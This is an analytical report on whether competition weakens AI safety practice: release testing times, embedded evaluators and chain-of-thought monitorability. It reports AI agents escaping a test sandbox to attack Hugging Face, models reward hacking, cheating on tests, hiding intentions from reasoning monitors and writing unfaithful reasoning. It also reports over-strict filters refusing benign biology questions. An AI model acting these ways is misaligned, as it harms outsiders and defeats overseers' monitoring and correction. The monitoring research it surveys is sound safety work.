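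Competition is easier to distinguish from most of these alternatives when a developer declines to take a measure alone but wants a rule that binds everyone. Such a developer probably does not regard the measure as useless, impossible or too expensive in itself. Anthropic's new RSP separately lists what the company will do on its own and what it would like all developers to be required to do. Where the second list is more demanding, the difference may well be due to competition. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should meet the stricter standard anyway, at least while it is ahead.

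The pattern can mislead, since a company can endorse a rule that may never pass without giving anything up. A rich company may also like rules that poorer rivals would struggle to follow. Tech Trenches accuses Anthropic of this. It thinks the company, having raised $81 billion in its share offering, can easily afford the waiting periods and government tests that Amodei wants. A company's private requests to legislators are therefore worth checking. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden parts of state law on AI safety.

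### Amodei's "race to the top"

Criticism of the draft bill led to an unusually detailed public argument about whether competition discourages safety at all. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which safety practices help companies compete for staff, and sometimes for customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that other companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits do this. He writes that the effect is strongest when the company setting the example leads the field, but that it does not disappear if that company falls behind.

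Anthropic has described a second, internal mechanism. If a framework forbids a release until safeguards are ready, commercial teams have a reason to want them early. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, published in May 2025, reports this argument but notes that the company could change its voluntary policy at will. The mechanism works only while everyone at the company expects the rule to hold, so the exception Anthropic added nine months later weakened it.

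Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism but doubts that setting an example from the front is worth the racing it requires. Anthropic's racing makes others race too, and he thinks even its best practices fall far short of what is needed. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to improve their chances of getting the job, which would mislead other companies about its importance. The main evidence for the mechanism is Amodei's experience of hiring. A better test would be to record which practices recruits cite and whether the companies they turned down then adopt them.

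Anthropic's first public answer to its critics came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino described the draft bill as a translation of some of the company's ideas into legislative language and promised to revise the part on state law. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, replied on 19 October that the company was still not addressing the central issue. Two days later, Amodei answered Calvin on X with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially while making AI safer, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*.

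Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Calvin's own list, which also had nine items. Four concerned speed: a team to design Anthropic's own chips, computing deals worth $500 billion, the 26 per cent of its AI development tasks that Claude now "leads", and heavy use of compute to speed up AI research. Two concerned policy: the new RSP and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal deployment. The last three were the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that attributed Claude's break-ins to other organisations' systems to misconfiguration rather than to the model's goals.

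Amodei called the first four ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. His explanation of the RSP change differs from the one Kaplan gave in February, which was about competitors. The two explanations are compatible, but one executive's statement is seldom enough to establish a motive, because another may give a different reason for the same decision.

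Amodei's nine decisions included support for California's AI safety law SB 53, public advocacy for giving the government power to block models, the February dispute with the Pentagon, support for limits on chip exports to China, a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, detailed risk reports and a gift of 5 per cent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Several of these are political positions, and export limits also hold back Chinese rivals, so they are hard to count as competitive sacrifices. The other two decisions are clearer sacrifices, because Anthropic held its Mythos models back from general release for four months and keeps its biological filters so strict that they hamper legitimate biologists, whom Amodei particularly wants as customers. He wrote that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models against Anthropic's. Understanding AI supports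 him on strictness in general. It judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model and found that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model.

If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic sometimes takes a safety measure even when rivals exploit it. That counts against the claim that competition always deters costly measures, but it doesn't support the claim that competition rewards safety, because Amodei presents these decisions as commercial sacrifices. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly but believes that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

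Calvin's list doesn't establish deterrence either. Computing deals and faster research may increase risk, but Anthropic did not drop a safety measure when it signed those deals or sped up its research. The changes to the company's safety policies come closest to meeting the third condition, and the two men disagree about whether the reason for those changes was good.

### A scale of verdicts

Each of the following verdicts applies to one developer and one decision, since a company may be deterred from a measure that another keeps.

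| Verdict | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated | All four conditions hold. A framework clause or a legally binding statement ties the decision to rivals' gains, and no other explanation accounts for it. |
| Likely | The first three conditions hold and the evidence favours rivals as the reason, for instance because a named executive blamed them and the company wants the same measure required of everyone. Another explanation could still be enough. |
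| Unproven | One of the first three conditions is in doubt, or the only evidence about rivals is timing, anonymous accounts or general warnings. |
| Contradicted | The developer took or kept the measure although it expected rivals to gain, or it dropped the measure for a reason that had nothing to do with them. |

On this scale, the claim that competition deterred Anthropic is unproven for its missing warning-sign evaluations and contradicted for its biological filters. Some real cases of deterrence will stay unproven because companies have little reason to publish the emails and meeting notes that would settle the matter.

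The label "contradicted" is also limited, since it applies to a measure only at the size the developer chose. If a company waits six weeks, competition did not deter that wait, but without rivals the company might have waited twelve. To show that competition shortened the wait, an analyst would need evidence of a longer plan, such as an earlier schedule or a recommendation from the company's safety staff.

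## Testing models for longer before release

OpenAI allowed up to six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Two years later, it reportedly gave some testers only days with its o3 model. The shorter testing time may have made o3's release riskier, depending on how testers use their time and how quickly they find flaws.

### From first checkpoint to release decision

Testing often starts on a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in training. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers typically first assess what the model can do, and then whether the safeguards are good enough for those abilities.

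In the first stage, called capability elicitation, testers try to bring out the most a model can do in a dangerous field. Refusals make this harder, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused so many protein-design tasks that the remaining results meant little. For OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had a version that does not refuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), that version set a new high score on a task about evading the safety screening of DNA orders, while the launch version refused the task outright. SecureBio uses fixed questions, multi-step computer tasks and open-ended conversations. Three of its biologists spent about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5.

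In misuse testing, testers pose as malicious users and try to get past a model's safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert work to find a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against harmful hacking requests, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

In alignment testing, staff check whether a model does things nobody asked for, such as exceeding its permissions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released on 3 September, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

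OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three ways outside evaluators can take part in testing: they run their own tests, review the company's methods, or try the model on tasks from their own profession. OpenAI offers them payment or free use of its models regardless of the results, and reviews what they write before they publish it.

When testers find a flaw, the developer repairs it and tests again, because a repair can fail or cause a new problem. This retesting is easy to cut short. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness AISI found in GPT-5.5 and that its other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

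### Which steps delay a release

Much of this testing need not delay a release. Teams can test a model's biology skills, hacking skills and alignment at the same time, and can start on early checkpoints while training continues. But an early checkpoint may differ from the model customers receive. A former OpenAI technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

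The last testing steps are the most likely to delay a release. Testers can't check the final safeguards before those exist, a late round of training can change behaviour they have already tested, and every serious fix requires a retest. A developer can avoid the delay by postponing a step until after the release, at some risk. A limited group of organisations already had GPT-5.6 Sol when SecureBio measured how well its safeguards recognise dangerous biology questions. The model refused 66 per cent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent.

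### OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Its sources were eight people whom TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes as OpenAI staff or outside testers. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, and one person familiar with that work said the testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Some testers had less than a week with o3.

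The sources also said testing had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to give models extra training on specialist data, to see how much they could then help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Decoder's summary, it had done this only with older, less capable models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient.

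At least one tester had more than days. METR had three weeks with o3 before its release, The Decoder reported, and found the model cheating on about 1 to 2 per cent of test cases. METR called its results preliminary and complained that it had relatively little time. Two months earlier, it had received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before release. The headline drop from "six months to days" therefore compares the longest testing period for one model with the shortest for another. Testing time probably did fall, but less sharply than that comparison suggests.

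### Testing time in 2026

Outside testers still had little time in 2026. In July, some told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several organisations often shared a single connection to a model, with a cap on its use, so they could not make up for the short time by running more tests at once. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

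The voluntary AEF-1 standard for independent testing calls for evaluators such as SecureBio to publish how much time they had, and some now do. SecureBio agreed on five business days with Astra, reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then received four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

| Model | Release | Testers | Time before release |
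|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | OpenAI staff and outsiders | up to six months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | one week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| o3 | April 2025 | others, according to the Financial Times | days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | four business days |

The table mixes organisations that test different things, so it can't show a steady decline. However, every outside test since 2025 lasted less than 20 business days.

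OpenAI's own tests of Astra lasted longer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It released the model 27 days after the announcement. If it already had a checkpoint suitable for biology tests, it could have given SecureBio most of the recommended 20 days without moving the release date.

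Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluations can be less rigorous when testing time is short and access is limited. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A US order of June 2026 calls for developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other partners get them, down from 90, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Compliance is voluntary. President Trump initially cancelled the order because he feared it would be too burdensome, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

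### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months, can avoid the rush before a launch. In September 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access similar to employees'. Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to companies, which NPR identified as a possible conflict of interest.

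OpenAI signed AI safety agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

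Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI has not kept chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain staff, and are not assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

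CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry embedded evaluators could take secrets to competitors, which may explain part of the reluctance. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, the company had both researchers accompanied on site and let them use only devices that stayed there. A leak would weaken a company's position against its competitors, and it could happen even if the evaluation didn't delay anything.

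### What extra weeks can find

A simple model shows what a developer gives up by testing for a shorter time. Suppose a model has one serious flaw that testers take eight weeks to find on average, and that they are equally likely to find it in any week if they have not found it yet. The chance of finding it within t weeks is then:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/8)

For one week, this is 12 per cent. The last column of the next table gives the chance that the model has such a flaw even though testers found nothing, assuming the chance was 20 per cent before testing.

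| Length of test | Chance of finding an existing flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 12% | 18% |
| 4 weeks | 39% | 13% |
| 8 weeks | 63% | 8% |
| 26 weeks | 96% | 1% |

A one-week test that finds nothing therefore gives almost no reassurance about a flaw of this kind. The eight-week average is an assumption, but it is close to the two months that testers reportedly needed to find some dangerous capabilities in GPT-4. Other flaws take far less time to find, such as the one AISI found in six hours. A week is ample time to find those, and the developer needs the remaining time to fix them and retest.

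Real models have many flaws, and testers find the easy ones first. If a flaw takes a year to find on average, eight weeks of testing has only a 14 per cent chance of finding it. A long run of weeks without a new flaw may therefore mean only that testers have already found the easy ones.

A developer can shorten testing by using more testers. Eight teams working independently for one week have the same 63 per cent chance of success as one team working for eight weeks. Testing then costs more but delays the release less, which is attractive when rivals are close behind. This doesn't work if the teams all try the same things or share one capped connection to the model.

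OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times depends on how much automation speeds up testing. For one week of automated testing to find as much as GPT-4's testers could in 26 weeks, automation would have to make discovery 26 times as fast. That speedup is plausible for fixed questions, since a computer can submit thousands of them overnight, but much less plausible for a biologist's open-ended conversation with a model.

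### When more testing adds little

Each additional week of testing finds less than the one before. In the example, the first week has a 12 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the ninth a 4 per cent chance and the twenty-seventh less than half a per cent. The earlier illustrative cost of $2.3 billion for a six-week delay works out to about $380 million a week. With a 20 per cent chance that the flaw exists, the first week is worth its cost if catching the flaw would prevent at least $16 billion of harm. That threshold rises to $44 billion for the ninth week and about $420 billion for the twenty-seventh. Much of the harm would fall on outsiders, so a company that counts only its own losses will stop testing early even without a rival.

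Testing for longer also adds little when testers use the wrong test, and they would do better to change it. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, NPR reports. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, running the same test for another month will reveal nothing. In a paper of November 2026, Anthropic argued that tests built on single prompts can miss harm that develops over a conversation, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

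Testing just before release can also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that a capable misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests, so release to customers is no longer the important barrier. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff use them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

During a test of hacking abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) describes a swarm of agents that broke out of a testing environment and acted without human direction. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

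The incident exposed dangerous behaviour, as a test should, but it also harmed an uninvolved company. Longer tests give agents more opportunities to escape. If the chance of escape is small and the same each week, doubling the length of the test nearly doubles the risk. Developers should therefore secure the test environment before they extend a hacking test.

OpenAI paused some training afterwards and rebuilt much of its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stronger isolation from the internet and repeated attempts by the company's best models to break out, which test whether the barriers hold. The engineering caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring alone adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed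 for the monitored activity, which includes tests in which models use tools.

### What longer testing costs

Evaluators told Axios that larger tests were using more and more compute and becoming too expensive to build. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, said a client wanted a harder hacking test based on unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

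Such sums are large for a nonprofit but small for a frontier developer. Anthropic's training compute costs roughly $460 million a week, if training still takes 60 per cent of its compute spending. Using 1 per cent of that compute for eight weeks of tests would cost $37 million, or $44 million after adding OpenAI's 20 per cent for monitoring. A developer that wanted thorough outside tests could easily pay for the compute.

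Delaying the release costs far more. Giving outside evaluators 20 business days instead of four would delay it by a little over three weeks if all the extra time were added to the schedule. The developer would lose about $0.3 billion in revenue on a release that adds $5 billion a year, and $1.2 billion on one that adds $20 billion. If the evaluators could start early enough on a checkpoint, the lost revenue would be close to zero.

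Increasing testing from one week to the 26 weeks GPT-4 received would cost $2.4 billion to $9.6 billion per release, plus the lost revenue from customers who left for good. At the recent rate of progress, scores on Epoch AI's index rise 6.7 points in 25 weeks, more than the gap between Anthropic and Google in September. The cost of longer testing ranges from tens of millions of dollars for a well-planned month of outside testing to nearly $10 billion for a six-month delay.

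### Did competition shorten the tests?

OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 meet the first three conditions for competitive deterrence. The company could test for months, had done so with GPT-4, and then gave at least some testers much less time. The evidence that competition was the motive is weaker. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, but OpenAI attributed the shorter tests to automation. One source, who called the hurry "reckless", attributed it to demand: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". A monopolist with eager customers would have the same reason to hurry. It is therefore plausible but unproven that competition shortened these tests. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company put rapid development ahead of safety, might bring out internal documents that settle the question.

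The short outside tests of 2026 have also not been shown to result from competition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes them to bargaining power, since evaluators depend on companies that can dictate the terms. Testers can also be excluded for political reasons. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld new models from AISI because the White House wanted American agencies to test them first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

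OpenAI made its in-house testing stricter only after the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to. Models must now pass a safety review before each new stage of use, and the company accepts that its new requirements slow its releases. If that is accurate, these reviews are an exception to the claim that competition deters longer testing.

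## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring chains of thought, the reasoning its models write out, would probably have caught its agents' attack on Hugging Face if the system had been running at the time. Such a system works only while the monitor, whether a person or another AI model, can follow what the model writes. Keeping the text readable may mean paying for longer reasoning or giving up a more efficient design, and a rival that does neither could sell a faster or cheaper model.

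### Why reasoning text can reveal intentions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information through a stack of layers, always from earlier to later ones. A late layer's result can return to an early layer only as text, which the model reads when it chooses the next token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the chain of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons), much as a person needs paper for long division. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to use words from human writing during pretraining.

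If an attack takes a lot of planning, a model therefore has to write down part of the plan. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which can expose misbehaviour on easier tasks. This evidence is less reliable because it depends on a habit that further training can remove.

The usual way of training reasoning models also helps keep their reasoning readable, because in RL developers mostly score only the final result. A model that cheats on a coding test then gains nothing by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. Models exploiting flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack" beforehand.

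Monitors can still miss a lot, because some harmful acts take little reasoning and a model may write down only the harmless steps.

### What makes reasoning less readable

Developers can spoil this evidence by rewarding or penalising what the reasoning contains. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned that a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them and keep misbehaving. Some developers do score the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two rewards that the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI used to train its R1 model. The helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but the safety reward scored both the summary and the reasoning.

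Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may also make its reasoning more pleasing. Korbak and colleagues add that even using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks could affect the reasoning over several training runs, because the developer removes only the cheating that the monitor detects and the rest survives.

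Pressure for short reasoning is harder to avoid, because every token adds expense and delay. A penalty on length can lead a model to skip steps that a monitor needs. Brevity also helps sell a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more token efficient" at hacking tasks than its predecessor.

A model's reasoning can drift from ordinary language if developers reward only results. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by rewarding it for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from the answer. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

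Finally, a developer can build a model that reasons with less text. Some research models reason in vectors, lists of numbers that pass from one step to the next without becoming words. A looped transformer still writes tokens, but it runs information through the same layers several times before choosing each one, which lets it do more reasoning between tokens. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which uses its 22 layers twice and so works like a 44-layer model without storing more weights.

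The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a looped model is no harder to monitor than an ordinary model of the same total depth. However, a developer may be able to train a looped model cheaply with few loops and add more later, whereas it can't deepen an ordinary model after training.

### What developers must do at each stage

The developer makes the first decision before pretraining, when it chooses the architecture. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer consider whether to go ahead with a design whose reasoning people can't monitor, and explain its decision in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a model.

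After pretraining, the developer can show the model examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek collected thousands of examples in a conversational style before it began RL on R1.

During RL, the developer should avoid rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning, hide it from the people who rate answers, and keep length penalties light. It should also test the monitorability of checkpoints during training. If monitorability falls, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, but loses the training done since. Anthropic spends an estimated $460 million a week on training compute, so a run that uses a tenth of it costs $46 million a week. Going back two weeks would waste $92 million and could delay the model by two weeks.

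Once the model is in use, the developer has to run the monitor and let the model reason for long enough on risky tasks. The developer could also show the reasoning to all users, who might report problems. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to do this, because embarrassing passages would tempt the developer to train the reasoning to look safe.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that if a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, a second model might translate it into text that a monitor can follow. Davies and Bearman write that no validated translator exists.

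Leaving a model's reasoning untrained is not always the safest choice, because training it directly might make the model behave better. Korbak and colleagues accept that a dramatic improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability.

### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is the disadvantage of a model whose reasoning a monitor can follow, compared with the best model the developer could offer without that requirement. The model may reason at greater length, perform worse or take longer to develop. The idea goes back to work by Baker and colleagues. A developer that leaves the reasoning alone gives up whatever it could have gained by training it.

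DeepSeek measured one such tax. To stop R1 from mixing languages, it added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The model receives an extra reward equal to the share of its words that are in the target language. If the target is English and 900 of 1,000 words are English, the reward is 0.9. To test the effect, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. The version trained with it did about as well in mathematics as the version without it, and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable text.

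The model was small, and the reward covered only one aspect of readability, since a text can be entirely in English and still omit the important step. The reward also scores the reasoning itself, but only for its language.

Before a developer can work out what it gives up to keep its models monitorable in general, it has to measure monitorability. OpenAI uses a set of tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that Melody Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the experimenters plant a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether it changed the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether its code cheats. The monitor may see only the reasoning,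 only the actions and answers, or everything.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

Guan and colleagues found that monitorability generally improves when models reason longer, and OpenAI saw the same pattern in its tests of Astra. A developer can therefore gain some monitorability by letting a model use more tokens to reason.

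OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that reasoning counts as output and a model can do the same task equally well with 4,000 or 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

| Part of the task | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 5,000 tokens | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Reasoning, 4,000 or 10,000 tokens | $0.20 | $0.50 |
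| Answer, 1,000 tokens | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total | $0.30 | $0.60 |

The longer reasoning doubles the price of the task, a monitorability tax of 100 per cent. At 100 tokens a second, it also makes the customer wait another minute.

The developer might do better with a smaller model that reasons for longer. If such a model costs half as much per token and needs 14,000 tokens of reasoning to do the task equally well, the total is $0.40 and the tax is 33 per cent. The monitor then has more than three times as much text to read as in the short version. This works only for tasks the smaller model can do.

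A developer can lower the tax by paying it only where monitoring matters most. Anthropic spends about $16 billion a year on inference, by the estimates used earlier. Doubling the compute for a tenth of that work would cost another $1.6 billion a year. Most of this would be an absolute cost. The positional cost would come from customers who left for a competitor with faster or cheaper answers.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

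OpenAI's tests require special tasks and a capable monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers a cheaper check, in which a language model gives each chain of thought two scores from 0 to 4. The legibility score measures how easily the user could follow the reasoning, and the coverage score measures how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text.

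| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gibberish, or not in the user's language | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Small pieces make sense | A few relevant steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense, or languages are mixed | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with occasional difficult phrases | Most steps |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout | Every step needed to reach the answer |

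The legibility and coverage scores are independent, so a complete proof in a language the user can't read gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind score only correct answers to hard problems, because the model may not need the text to solve an easy problem, and a wrong answer may come with muddled reasoning simply because the model was confused. They don't deduct points for wrong turns or wordiness.

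To check the method, the researchers deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Putting the text into code or an invented language sharply lowered legibility, and deleting paragraphs lowered coverage. They then scored five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, as a percentage of the maximum. All five scored above 97 per cent for legibility and above 95 per cent for coverage. R1, which occasionally switched to Chinese, scored 99.2 per cent for legibility, equivalent to losing a single point on about one chain of thought in 31.

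These scores show how readable a model's reasoning is when the model isn't hiding anything. A chain of thought could score 4 on both scales and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

### The decline in Astra's monitorability

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability from earlier models to Astra. Most of the drop from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from shorter chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, although Astra remained harder to monitor in two sets of tests. Monitors given only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors given everything generally did worse.

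Astra also relies less on written reasoning than Sol does. The UK's AISI tested it on competition mathematics without letting it write any reasoning, and estimated that it could solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high, since the model might have seen some of the problems in training. If it is roughly right, Astra can skip written steps on many tasks where earlier models needed them.

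AISI found that Astra's reasoning is still generally understandable, though it is more compressed than Sol's and has more phrases of unclear meaning. More worryingly, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93 per cent of AISI's samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. Reasoning that a model can shape this easily is less reliable for monitoring.

OpenAI hasn't fully explained the change. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning in training, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over the reasoning text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes earlier claims by The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, the technique behind looped transformers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,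 replied that the company had limited how far it used the design. According to Davies and Bearman, no frontier developer has confirmed using an architecture that reasons in vectors instead of text.

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its tests showed that the model followed safety restrictions more often than Sol did. It also began monitoring all external use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The company says it will not accept further losses beyond a limit, for which it gave no figure, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is studying alternatives, including monitoring a model's internal activations, and some proposals would make further scaling depend on progress in understanding those activations.

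Other developers report milder problems. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. They add that Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's, particularly about its Mythos models.

### Can a monitor trust what it reads?

Readable reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen. A model may compute its answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation from writing more tokens, even though the words have little to do with that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice or order of words.

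Researchers can plant a hint that changes a model's answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. They can also alter or remove part of the reasoning and see whether performance suffers. They can look for hidden information by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. A drop in performance would suggest that the exact wording mattered.

OpenAI's report on Astra describes tests with health questions in which planted information shifted the model's answers, but the model's reasoning contained a plausible justification that seemed independent of that information. A monitor reading the reasoning would have had difficulty detecting the influence.

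Korbak and colleagues reply that a chain of thought can be useful without being complete. A monitor needs only enough evidence to detect serious misbehaviour, and a model can't easily leave out steps it has to write down to solve the task. OpenAI's tests partly support this argument, because monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

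The reply is convincing for hard tasks but weak for easy ones. A suspicious passage is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one means little if the model could have done the task without written reasoning. As models become able to do more tasks this way, a clean chain of thought is reassuring for fewer of them. A developer that relies on monitoring therefore also needs to find out which dangerous tasks its model can do without written reasoning, as *A Concrete Roadmap* recommends.

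### Proposed disclosures

A company can't easily tell whether its rivals are still accepting the monitorability tax. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish enough information to make this clear. They scored 21 possible disclosures on criteria including how much each would reveal and how easily outsiders could verify it, and they recommend five.

| Disclosure | What the developer would provide |
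|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results of tests for all three kinds of unfaithful reasoning |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone |

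As of mid-October 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each disclosed uplift in full and the other four items in part. Their methods differ too much to compare directly.

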